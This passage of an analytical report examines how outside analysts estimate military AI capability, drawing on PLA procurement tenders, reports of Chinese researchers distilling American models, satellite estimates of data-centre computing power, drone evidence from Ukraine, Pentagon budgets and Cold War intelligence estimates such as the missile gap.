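4. They used the model to extract each project's title, value, winner and bidders, and checked a subset by hand. In the later study of requests for proposal, the model also translated the documents, and the researchers consulted the Chinese text during their own review.
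5. They looked up every organisation with at least two awards, credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies, and sorted the organisations by type. Merging the subsidiaries reduced 439 organisations to 338.

The third step can let errors through, because nobody has to look at a notice when both tests make the same mistake. The keyword test was also broad. Its terms included the Chinese for "analysis", "simulation" and "optimization", which could describe much ordinary software. The definition covered any non-medical contract that might involve AI, hardware that might enable it, or data collection. An "AI-related" contract in these studies may therefore be for something few people would call AI.

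Any count of Chinese AI tenders depends heavily on the researcher's keywords. *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), by the data company Datenna, searched more than 850,000 PLA records since 2020 for two keywords, which it translates as "smart" and "intelligence", and flagged 1,617 tenders. CSET's broader search found over five times as many requests in only two years.

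Sorting the suppliers involves judgement too. McFaul and colleagues classify firms that do not report state ownership as nontraditional vendors. The most successful of these was iFlytek Digital, with 20 contracts. Until 2021 it was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company with links to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, and iFlytek executives owned it after that. The rule is clear and easy to repeat, but it relies on what firms choose to reveal.

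### Three studies of Chinese military purchases

CSET has published three large studies of this kind. The first was *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021). The three are easy to confuse, but their totals measure different things.

| Study | Type of document | Period | AI-related records | What each record shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk and colleagues | Equipment contracts | April to November 2020 | 343, from more than 66,000 records of all kinds | A purchase |
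| McFaul and colleagues | Contract award notices | 2023 and 2024 | 2,857 | A chosen supplier |
| Probasco and colleagues | Requests for proposal | 2023 and 2024 | More than 9,000 | A demand |

About 21,000 of the 66,000 records from 2020 were equipment contracts, one of the study's authors wrote in Breaking Defense (2021). The team sorted the 343 that involved AI into seven categories. More than a third were for intelligent and autonomous vehicles, including drones. Command and control systems and automated targeting software were the least common purchases, and most of them seemed designed to support human decisions.

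Fedasiuk saw this as a reason to doubt the most alarming predictions, including the claim that China was automating nuclear launch. The contracts are much better evidence that China was seeking drones than that it was not automating nuclear launch, because an army automating its nuclear forces would be unlikely to advertise for a supplier.

He also reported the team's estimate that China and the United States spent about the same on military AI, probably more than $1.6 billion. The published contract award notices from 2023 and 2024 that state a value add up to only $535.5 million, so an estimate of total spending has to include assumptions about purchases that outsiders cannot see.

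McFaul and colleagues found more than eight times as many contracts as the first study, but they covered two years and included services, while the first study covered eight months and only equipment. The two totals therefore can't show how much Chinese purchases grew. It is fairer to compare the same months within the second study. The PLA published 1,039 AI-related award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20 percent. (The study says 16 percent, apparently by mistake.) Even this shows growth in purchases only if the PLA published about the same share of its contracts in both years.

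The 2,857 contracts went to 1,560 organisations, and the team studied the 338 that had won at least two. State-owned firms with long military ties were among the biggest individual suppliers, led by CETC with 90 contracts. State-owned firms' contracts averaged about $747,000, over four times the average for nontraditional vendors. But 243 of the 338 were nontraditional vendors, which together won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned firms or research institutions. This fits the idea that the PLA publishes tenders to reach new suppliers.

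It is less clear how open the competition was. Nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts for which they were known to have bid, and state-owned firms won 63 percent. McFaul and colleagues think this challenges the idea that state firms face little competition, though they acknowledge that the notices list at most the three best bids. The comparison is also limited to organisations that had won at least twice, so it would exclude a small company that bid ten times and always lost.

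### What the PLA asked for in 2023 and 2024

Probasco and colleagues studied requests for proposal, which usually describe the desired product in more detail than award notices do. They reviewed a large subset of their 9,000 documents by hand, focusing on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting.

The researchers found many requests for decision support systems. Some were for software to follow world events through news, social media and business data and predict unrest or political tension. Others were for battlefield use, including a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. They suggest that the PLA may want such systems partly because it distrusts its officers' judgement.

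Many requests were about detecting ships and submarines. The PLA wanted software to combine data from different sensors, recognise underwater objects from sonar, and map the noise, temperature and salinity of the sea, since a submarine is easier to find against a known background. Much of this would also be useful for fishing, research or weather forecasting. The researchers assumed a military or security purpose because the PLA was the buyer.

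The PLA also wanted to make and detect deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images, video or audio. One request was for a "fake sample library" that would gather material in at least ten languages and let users replace people's faces and heads in videos. Another was for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. Other requests covered facial recognition at bases, tools to recover deleted data from phones, and ways to interfere with satellite communications.

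Most budgets were small, and many buyers wanted the work done within three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA was experimenting and building prototypes, and think it had low expectations for each project. Many requests required a bidder to have been in business for at least three years, so the short deadlines do not necessarily mean that the buyers welcomed start-ups.

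The study has important limits. It includes no classified documents, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons systems. They did not count requests by technique or military task, because some were too vague and others covered several tasks. A reader therefore can't tell whether "many requests" for undersea detection means thirty or three hundred. The researchers also generally included space and cyber requests even though some didn't make clear whether the buyer wanted AI.

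The 2026 study also does not cite individual requests, because the documents are sensitive and no longer online, though the researchers invite readers to contact them with questions. Most readers therefore cannot tell whether the researchers left out anything important or misread a document. By contrast, CSET published the data behind the 2021 study as *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning* so that others could check the work.

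Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* calls the study "unusually direct evidence" of what the PLA's investments in AI look like in practice. The study gives analysts more direct evidence of what PLA buyers wanted than a speech about intelligentized warfare can, but it is less direct evidence of an arms race. Probasco and colleagues find that the PLA emphasised uses of AI that would counter American advantages, especially at sea and in space. If so, part of China's effort responds to the United States. But the PLA would want to find American submarines even if the US Navy had no AI, and nobody can say how much of the effort is a response without counts by task.

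### American models in Chinese defence research

Academic papers and patents can fill some of the gaps in procurement records, because they describe how researchers built something. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report from July 2026, covers more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, many of them about how defence researchers use American AI. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, had analysed over 60 of the papers. Reuters verified the literature and found about two dozen further cases with military links.

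The documents describe distillation, in which developers use the outputs of a powerful model to train a smaller one. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941 wanted software that could summarise military source code, but considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. So they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of code and used these to train a Chinese model that could run entirely within military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a system to monitor social media.

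Outsiders could hardly have learned these details from a tender or a strategy. However, Cheung (2026) points out in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* that military journals often take a year or two to publish. The papers therefore describe work with the models of 2023 and 2024, and he regards them as showing the "floor" of Chinese capabilities. This is reasonable for what Chinese researchers know how to do, but PLA units may have less, since a method that works in a laboratory may never reach them.

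Even a military unit's identity can be uncertain. Reuters describes Unit 96941 as an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, because the PLA gives that force unit numbers beginning with 96. The two accounts suggest different uses for the software.

Three of Cheung's notes also seem to be misplaced. For example, his note on the social media system cites a paper about attacks on AI in military command systems, while a paper on text classification appears under another claim. These mistakes probably do not affect his main findings, and readers can spot them because he gives the authors and titles. Nobody outside the research team could find similar mistakes in the 2026 study of requests.

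Reuters followed up in November with a review of more than 300 documents, including company disclosures and job notices, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). This broader collection showed that distillation had spread from academic experiments into Chinese industry, but it could not show how much distillation had contributed to Chinese AI. An American official said Washington considered large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

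### From a request to a working system

After the PLA issues a request for proposal, it still has to choose a supplier, the supplier has to deliver a working system, and units have to adopt it. The chance that a request leads to a system in use is the product of the chances of completing each step, given that the project completed the earlier ones.

To use invented numbers, suppose 60 percent of requests lead to a contract, 70 percent of the contracts produce working software, and units adopt 30 percent of that software. Then the chance is

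0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 ≈ 0.13

or about 13 systems in use for every hundred requests. If the three chances are instead 40, 50 and 10 percent, the result is only 2 systems. If they are 80, 90 and 50 percent, it is 36. Moderate uncertainty about each step thus becomes great uncertainty about the result. But even the lowest of these rates would give 180 systems from 9,000 requests, so a sceptic who expects most projects to fail should still expect the PLA to end up with a good deal of AI, some of it in cameras and translation tools.

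It is tempting to estimate the first step by dividing the 2,857 award notices by the 9,000 requests, which gives a little under a third. That would be a mistake, for several reasons:

- The requests include early notices of an intention to buy as well as open tenders, so one purchase may appear more than once.
- The awards include purchases from a single supplier without competition, which may never have had a public request.
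- A request from December 2024 would usually lead to an award in 2025, outside the period of the study.
- The PLA may not publish every award, and some of those it did publish in early 2023 are missing from the data.

A better method would be to match each request with its own award notice and then look for later signs of the product. Probasco and colleagues did not try to measure adoption, but they hope their findings will show other researchers where to look.

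Some requests fail. WireScreen, a data company that studied PLA procurement records for American AI chips, found failed tenders and shortages of suppliers after the United States restricted exports, but also disguised purchases and continued access through intermediaries. One banned Nvidia chip, the A100, appears in 177 records, but a record may cover only a few chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*, an Nvidia spokesman replied that advanced AI systems usually need at least a hundred thousand chips, and that the documents showed a minuscule number. Nvidia has an interest in this argument because it wants to sell chips, but he was right that counting records doesn't establish how many chips they cover.

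Success can also make a project harder to follow. McFaul and colleagues explain that a firm that completes a public contract may gain access to later contracts that the PLA awards privately. If a trial version of Larkspur worked well, the order for 50 more copies might therefore never appear online. An outsider would see one small contract and then nothing, just as if the trial had failed.

How much a purchase reveals depends on the product. In 2020 some PLA units were buying ready-to-use commercial drones and surveillance software. A contract for these products is good evidence that a unit would soon have the capability, though not that the unit could use it well in war. A three-month contract to develop an algorithm for recognising submarines is much weaker evidence, because the supplier may fail.

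### What a planted tender could do

The PLA might also publish a false tender to deceive foreign readers. This is plausible, though the documents CSET studied do not seem to include a proven case. In a report on generative AI in the PLA's intelligence work, the threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) raises the problem of false information meant to mislead Western analysts and make open sources less useful.

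A false tender could make the PLA look more advanced than it is, or lead a rival to spend money on defences against a system that does not exist. It might also affect foreign laws. In April 2026, shortly before a US House committee was due to discuss tighter restrictions on chip sales to China, McFaul and Bresnick presented evidence from PLA procurement documents in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Anyone in Beijing who followed that debate would know that American policymakers hear about these tenders.

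Ten false tenders would be only about 0.1 percent of a collection of 9,000, so they could hardly change a broad finding such as the PLA's wide interest in decision support. They could distort findings about a narrow field more. If a study finds "several" requests for one kind of space targeting and three are false, the apparent trend may be mostly invented. Researchers are also most likely to describe striking requests, and journalists to repeat them, so a single false one could receive far more attention than a hundred requests for data storage.

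A fake tender would also mislead Chinese companies, and some would spend money preparing bids for a contract that did not exist. If the PLA did this often, companies would have less reason to answer its genuine tenders, which would defeat the purpose of publishing them. The PLA could add a false award notice, but it would then have to name a winner, and analysts could examine that company's staff, registration and other business.

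Analysts can partly guard against fake tenders by looking for supporting evidence from people with different reasons for producing it, such as a supplier's accounts, an engineer's paper or a job advertisement. A lack of such evidence doesn't prove that a tender was fake, because genuine tenders also fail and a genuine project may leave no further public record.

The PLA can mislead outsiders more easily by leaving things out than by publishing false tenders. It can publish tenders for cameras, translation software and small experiments while ordering its most important systems privately from firms it already trusts. An analyst who suspects that a tender is false can look for the contract that should follow it, but has no such starting point when the PLA publishes no tender.

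## The view that computing power and observed use tell more than doctrine

Some analysts set stated intentions aside and measure what is hard to hide: chips, data centres, budgets, and systems that forces have used. A state can order Larkspur without publishing a tender, but running AI on a large scale requires chips, which use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. When a state sends drones into battle, the enemy films them and picks up the wreckage.

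A civilian case illustrates why proponents of this view prefer satellite images to announcements. In April 2025 Khazna, a company building a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the site's steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares this claim with a satellite image from 18 days earlier, in which the builders had not finished the foundations. The steel was only nearing completion around August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but the images showed how far the work had got.

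### Estimating computing capacity from images

Satellites cannot photograph the chips inside a building. But nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and large AI data centres usually have cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can see it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how this research group gets from fans on a roof to an estimate of computing capacity:

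1. Analysts find a site through news reports, company statements or the images themselves. Rows of cooling units and backup generators, with an electrical substation nearby, distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. In China the substation is often inside a building.
2. They count the cooling units, count and measure the fans, and estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products.
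3. They multiply the capacity per unit by the number of units, then divide by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies. The result is the IT power, meaning the electricity available to the computers.
4. They divide the IT power by the electricity each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. If they don't know the type of chip, they infer it from what the owner was buying a few months earlier.
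5. They convert the total into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated that they could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which is about 212 megawatts by the industry's standard conversion.

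Permits are a useful check in the United States, where data centres normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators. The generators' total power often matches the site's peak demand, though it can be much lower at the largest sites. Permits can also describe buildings that do not exist yet. Epoch AI therefore compares sources where it can. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building.

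Epoch AI thinks 80 percent of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. This error range may be somewhat optimistic, because Epoch tuned its cooling model partly on the same reference cases it uses to measure the errors. Epoch can also misidentify equipment. When it mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, it calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

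The federation's study found that Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published capacity was 300. The study's author had worked on Epoch AI's project, so this is not an independent test. The study also cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who wrote in 2024 that the number and type of chips are hard to determine from images. Epoch AI's method is largely consistent with this, since it relies on other evidence for the type of chip.

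### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Epoch AI applied the method to a campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, describe three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. They left out the north zone because it has few cooling towers, and modern AI servers tend to use over ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average. That left four finished buildings, with an estimated IT power capacity of 286 megawatts.

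Three of the four seemed to be running. In some images the roof fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when something moves while the satellite is taking the picture, and another image seemed to show water vapour above a cooling tower. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) adds that cars were parked outside one building.

Epoch AI then assumed that about 76 percent of the racks were occupied, which reduces the 286 megawatts to about 217. The three running buildings account for 170 of these. From estimates of Huawei's sales, and a lag of four months between sale and use, Cottier and Bye inferred that the buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C is worth about 0.76 of an H100, so the newer chips supply

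105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100-equivalents

and the older ones bring the total to about 81,000. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000.

The occupancy rate is one of the weaker assumptions. It is a reported figure for the whole Horinger New Area, so Huawei's own buildings could be fuller or emptier. Moving fans show that a building is in use, but not how many racks are full. The number of chips is at least plausible, since it would be about 11 percent of the 910C chips Huawei had sold by the end of March.

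Cottier and Bye arrive at 7 percent because Colossus 2, in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing capacity as Horinger. If their figure for Colossus 2 is right, the confidence interval for Horinger implies a share between about 3 and 12 percent. That range is wide, but even at 12 percent, Colossus 2 would have about eight times Horinger's capacity.

The percentage also changes as builders finish new halls. Epoch AI has since put Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which would reduce Horinger's share to 5.5 percent. If Huawei's fourth building opens in late December, as Epoch AI expects, the share will return to about 7 percent.

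### From one campus to a country

The 7 percent figure compares only two sites, so it does not measure China's total computing power against America's. Horinger may not be China's largest site, since Cottier and Bye say that two others probably match or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts one of those two at 123,000 H100-equivalents, about 50 percent more than Horinger.

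National comparisons depend heavily on what the analyst counts. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count data centres of all kinds and find that China has over 24 gigawatts, more than two fifths of America's 56. Their firm sells this data, which gives it a reason to stress that published estimates of China's capacity differ 15-fold. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply each chip's performance by the number produced, and expect Huawei's output of computing power to be roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Both comparisons could be right, because a gigawatt of old web servers is of little use for AI, and Chinese companies do not get all their computing power from Huawei.

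Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. ServerNews (2026), a Russian trade site, relays a South China Morning Post report that China's remote access to foreign cloud services is equivalent to about a million H100s this year and will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. This year's figure is already 12 times the estimate for Horinger, and images of Inner Mongolia would not show this capacity. The PLA would be unwise to put secret data on foreign servers, but a Chinese company could train a general model on them and later supply the model to the PLA.

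### Drones in Ukraine

Evidence from a war shows what forces actually use. In his October 2025 interview with Rodriguez, Paul Scharre said that there were certainly tens of thousands of drones on the front lines in Ukraine, but that people steered most of them remotely and the drones did not really cooperate. He said that 10,000 drones coordinating an attack would change how armies fight much more than 10,000 drones that each find their own target. Neither was normal practice in Ukraine when he spoke.

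Wreckage supports the first part of his description. Both sides fly many drones that trail several kilometres of fibre-optic cable, so that jamming cannot cut the link to the pilot. These drones are plainly built for a person to steer. Other wreckage suggests more autonomy. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported that a Russian drone called the V2U contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run image recognition on board, and that the drone could find and select targets by itself. The computer is evidence that the drone could analyse video in flight, but it does not prove that the drone could select targets, because the same computer could help it navigate without satellite signals.

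Video is harder to interpret. Some drones have software that follows a target over the last few hundred metres after the pilot has marked it, so they can still hit it if jamming breaks the link. The footage may show a box around a vehicle, but the box would look the same whether the pilot or the software chose the vehicle. Armed forces also publish their hits far more readily than their misses, so nobody can work out a success rate from the clips online.

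Operators can explain what the box meant and whether crews trust the software. Scharre relays accounts from the front that neither side can gather forces for an assault without drones seeing them, which helps explain why the lines move so little. But a pilot knows mainly his own unit, and a unit seeking donations or a manufacturer seeking orders has a motive to call its drone autonomous.

None of this evidence reliably shows whether a human approved a strike. The wreckage would be the same whether an officer approved an attack on a particular truck or sent a drone to attack any vehicle it found in a square kilometre. The orders and the control station's records might show which happened, but the force that launched the drone keeps those. Even a record of approval would not show how much thought went into it, which was the central dispute about Israel's Lavender.

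Larkspur would be even harder to observe, because it only recommends targets. If a commander followed its recommendations, the shells would leave the same craters as shells aimed without it. Battlefield evidence is therefore much better at revealing AI in drones than in headquarters, where most decision support systems work.

### Adoption and the budget

Scharre thinks the United States and China are competing over whose armed forces can learn to use AI well. In his view, most military revolutions have depended less on who had a technology first, or had the best version, than on who found the best way to use it. Armies had to work out how to use tanks and aeroplanes, and often could not tell which ideas were right until they fought.

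A related claim is that how quickly armed forces field AI matters more than how good the model is. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, argues that an American lead of a few months means little when armed forces need years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the site that once models are "good enough", the advantage comes from deployment speed, operational data, links to command systems and willingness to use AI in real work. This is convincing for Larkspur, because a slightly better model would help an army less than radios that deliver the list before the guns move.

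The claim is weaker for cyber operations. Scharre expects AI adoption to be fastest there because few physical logistics slow it down, so an attacker could use a better model soon after getting it. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec points out that China has unreleased models, and that the real gap in model quality could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

Scharre argued that there is no arms race in spending, citing the fact that AI made up roughly 1 percent of the American defence budget. According to MeriTalk, which covers government technology, the Pentagon requested $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control in fiscal year 2027. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) gives the total request as $1,450 billion, which puts the share at about 4 percent. But $46 billion of the AI money is for a multi-year effort to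 build a "sovereign AI arsenal", and without it the share falls below 1 percent.

The category leaves out drones. Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists $53.6 billion for "drone dominance" and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems separately. Counting them makes a large difference:

| What counts as AI | Request | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
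| AI and joint command and control, without the multi-year arsenal | $12.5 billion | 0.9% |
| AI and joint command and control | $58.5 billion | 4.0% |
| The same, plus drones and other autonomous systems | $132.7 billion | 9.2% |

The last figure overstates spending on AI because it includes drones that people steer and weapons for shooting drones down. The others probably include command systems with little AI in them. All of them leave out AI inside aircraft or satellite programmes, what companies spend on developing models before the Pentagon buys access, and secret spending. The department mentions classified space programmes without giving their cost, and says that further details on missile defence are available "at a higher classification".

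The figures are also only a request. The Pentagon wants $350 billion of the total through reconciliation, which requires a separate bill. According to Defence Blog, a military news site, the $350 billion includes all of the $4.2 billion requested for a new programme of government-owned AI infrastructure, which had no funding in the previous two years.

Scharre's 1 percent is no longer a reliable figure for what the Pentagon wants to spend on AI, though it may still be close to what it spends in an ordinary year. His broader argument still holds at 4 percent, because the department requested more for its nuclear forces ($71.4 billion) and because funding AI does not ensure that soldiers will use it. Estes considers turning prototypes into systems that people trust and use the Pentagon's biggest obstacle.

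Scharre does worry about a different kind of arms race, one in speed. If one side's machines decide faster, even if they decide badly, the other side may feel it has to remove people from its own decisions to keep up. This change would not appear in a budget. He also thinks two states might learn whose drone swarm was better only by fighting.

### Capacity without intent

The main objection to measuring computing power is that the same chips have civilian and military uses. Huawei's campus probably has many kinds of users, and Epoch AI says only that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, may own and use the chips at the larger site. Epoch AI acknowledges that it sometimes cannot tell who uses a data centre or how much of it they use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that even the American government cannot know how China uses its computing power without something like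 a rule requiring providers to identify their customers.

Commercial demand could also make the United States and China look as if they were racing, since companies in both countries are building data centres to sell AI services.

Besides, many military systems need little computing. Suppose that training Larkspur takes 500 H100-equivalents for a month (an invented number). That is 0.6 percent of Horinger's estimated capacity. At Horinger's ratio of power to computing, it would need about one megawatt. An army could supply that in an ordinary building on a base without attracting much notice. An estimate for the whole campus would not help anyone decide whether the army had built Larkspur.

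Military use of AI is also easy to hide. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified American government networks, according to The Cipher Brief, and had a $200 million Pentagon contract from July 2025. The contract is public, but outsiders cannot tell how many officers used the models or what they used them for.

Defenders of the measurements reply that an upper bound is still useful, because a state cannot use more computing power for its military than it can get, whatever its secret plans. This is right, but adding up the known data centres gives only a minimum. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range from 30 to 79 percent, and a secret military site could be in the part it has not found.

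An analyst has to estimate the most computing power the PLA could have from the supply of chips. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, equal to about 690,000 Nvidia H100s. The analyst would also have to add older Huawei chips, other Chinese makers' chips, Nvidia chips that China imported or smuggled, and computing rented abroad. Each addition makes the total less certain. Still, to secretly run a site as large as Colossus 2 on 910C chips, the PLA would need more of them than Huawei had sold to all its customers by that date.

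Such a limit is most useful for judging claims about very large general models, including the claim that China is making an all-out push for AGI. It hardly constrains a targeting system like Larkspur.

Construction also gives outsiders some warning. At Horinger, the first building began operating 20 months after workers started clearing the land. In August 2026 only one new building was under construction there, and Epoch AI expects it to open in February 2028, when the campus would reach about 141,000 H100-equivalents. One report suggests that the campus could eventually have up to 50 buildings. If Huawei builds them, cleared ground should be visible more than a year before the chips are running.

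## How well outside estimates of secret programmes have held up

Some military secrets eventually come out through satellites, defectors, archives or the collapse of the state that kept them, and anyone can then compare the old estimates with the facts. The best-documented cases come from the Cold War, when officials with clearances made most of the estimates. These officials were outside the Soviet programmes they studied, but they had more information than analysts without clearances.

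### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready some time between mid-1960 and mid-1961. Politicians were soon arguing about a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour.

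The agencies revised their forecast repeatedly over the next four years. The figures below come mainly from *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history that was secret until 2011. The first row gives the number of missiles, and the others give the number of launchers.

| Date of estimate | Forecast for mid-1961 | Forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 | None |
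| February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| August 1960 | Little changed | 200, 400 or 700, depending on the agency |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (for September itself) | 75–125 |
| **Actual number** | **4** | **91** |

The February 1960 forecast looked less than a year and a half ahead and was at least 35 times too high.

The agencies had good evidence about the missile itself. Radar stations in Turkey and elsewhere followed the test flights, U-2 spy planes photographed the test range, and analysts correctly estimated that the warhead weighed about 6,000 pounds. They knew much less about how many missiles the Soviets were building and where they were putting them. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) includes a February 1961 briefing note by Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates. Kent called the evidence on production and deployment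 "fragmentary and equivocal" and wrote that his colleagues would have preferred to give no numbers. They included numbers because the weapon was too important to leave out.

By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range. This baffled two CIA analysts, Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow. They had asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles, and concluded that a force of 500 would need up to half a million construction workers and leave signs almost everywhere. But most of the agencies blamed poor coverage, and reasoned that the failure to find sites was not evidence that there were none.

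A failed search is stronger evidence that nothing is there when it has covered more ground. Suppose, for illustration, that ten launch sites were scattered at random across the likely territory. A search of a tenth of that territory would miss all ten about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), while a search of half would miss them all about once in a thousand times (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001).

On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph two of the suspected sites, which ended the flights. American satellites returned their first usable pictures of the Soviet Union that August, and in the summer of 1961 analysts used better pictures to identify two ICBM complexes. By then Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for the CIA and Britain, had told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of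 a huge programme that hardly existed.

The agencies cut their figures in September 1961. Their reasoning is in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They now had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, so the sites they had not found could not be very numerous. For mid-1963 they counted complexes of eight launchers each. At the low end, they assumed 10 launchers in service, six complexes under construction and two more starting by the end of the year:

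10 + (8 × 8) = 74

For the high estimate, they assumed 25 launchers in service and 12 complexes, which gives 121. They rounded the low and high estimates to 75 and 125, and the true figure of 91 fell within that range.

The earlier forecasts were wrong mainly because of a Soviet decision that radar could not detect. American analysts later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy very few of their first ICBMs and wait for a better one. The missile worked, but it was enormous and its fuel could not stay in it for long. The analysts had earlier seen tests continue and assumed that large-scale deployment would follow.

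The services also drew different conclusions from the same evidence. In August 1960 the Army and Navy forecast 200 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, and the Air Force forecast 700. The estimate carried 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter say supported the short-term interests of the individual services. When the Soviets stopped testing for a long period in 1958 and 1959, the Air Force thought the missile was finished and already being deployed. The Army, the Navy and the CIA correctly suspected technical trouble.

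### Accurate counts and poor forecasts

After 1961 US intelligence agencies could count Soviet ICBMs well, but their forecasts became too low. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the agencies expected in 1964 that the Soviet Union would have between 400 and 700 ICBM launchers by mid-1970. The Soviet Union had 1,371 by then, and even the Air Force had forecast no more than 900. The forecasters had assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack. Garthoff finds this assumption hard to understand, since the United States also wanted deterrence and was already building more than 1,000.

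The September 1961 estimate was very accurate about ICBMs but wrong about missiles aimed at Europe and other nearby regions. It forecast that these would level off at 350 to 450 launchers, but the total reached 709. American officials thought of Europe as a secondary theatre and assumed that Soviet planners did too, which Garthoff calls mirror-imaging. Satellites could show sites under construction, which were a fair guide to the next year or two, but longer forecasts depended on judging what the Soviets wanted.

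In one case a public Soviet statement was more accurate than the secret American estimate. In January 1960 Khrushchev said that the Soviet armed forces had 3,624,000 people, while American intelligence agencies had estimated 4,325,000. The CIA asked the American services to justify their figures in detail, and often they could not. Within months the agencies agreed that Khrushchev was largely correct. He had exaggerated his missile force to frighten Washington, but he had less reason to exaggerate the size of his army when he was announcing troop cuts.

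### China's tunnels and silos

In 2011 Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official who taught at Georgetown University, and his students finished a long study of the tunnels where China hides nuclear missiles. Chinese state media had reported about 5,000 kilometres of tunnels. The students also used satellite images, military journals, blogs and a television drama about the missile force. Karber suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads, when most specialists thought it had no more than a few hundred.

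The study was useful on the tunnels, but their length is weak evidence of how many warheads are inside, because a state with few missiles may also dig long tunnels to hide them. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists traced the high warhead figure through internet posts to a Hong Kong magazine article from the 1990s, so what looked like several sources was probably one.

Critics also checked the claim against China's supply of plutonium. At about four kilograms per warhead, Karber's upper figure of 3,000 warheads would need 12 tonnes, and specialists estimated at the time that China had made roughly two. In 2020 the Pentagon put the number of warheads in the low 200s. China has never published a count, so Karber's figure can only be compared with other estimates, but the Pentagon's would have to be too low by more than a factor of ten for his to be right.

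Ten years later, analysts without clearances did much better. In June 2021 Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute reported that commercial satellite images showed about 120 missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen, in Gansu province. The builders had put up large domes to hide the work, which stood in a regular grid a few kilometres apart. In July, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported a second field near Hami, in Xinjiang, and in August a researcher at an American Air Force institute found a third. The Pentagon later confirmed three fields with at least 300 silos.

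US Strategic Command said that the public had discovered what it had been saying all along, so officials with secret sources probably knew about at least some of the silos first. The images let other people check, but they did not show how many silos would hold missiles. China could have filled them all, or moved a few missiles among many silos so that an enemy would have to attack every one. The tunnels had presented much the same difficulty, though this time Lewis and Eveleth did not turn their count of silos into a count of warheads.

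### The glide vehicle that surprised officials

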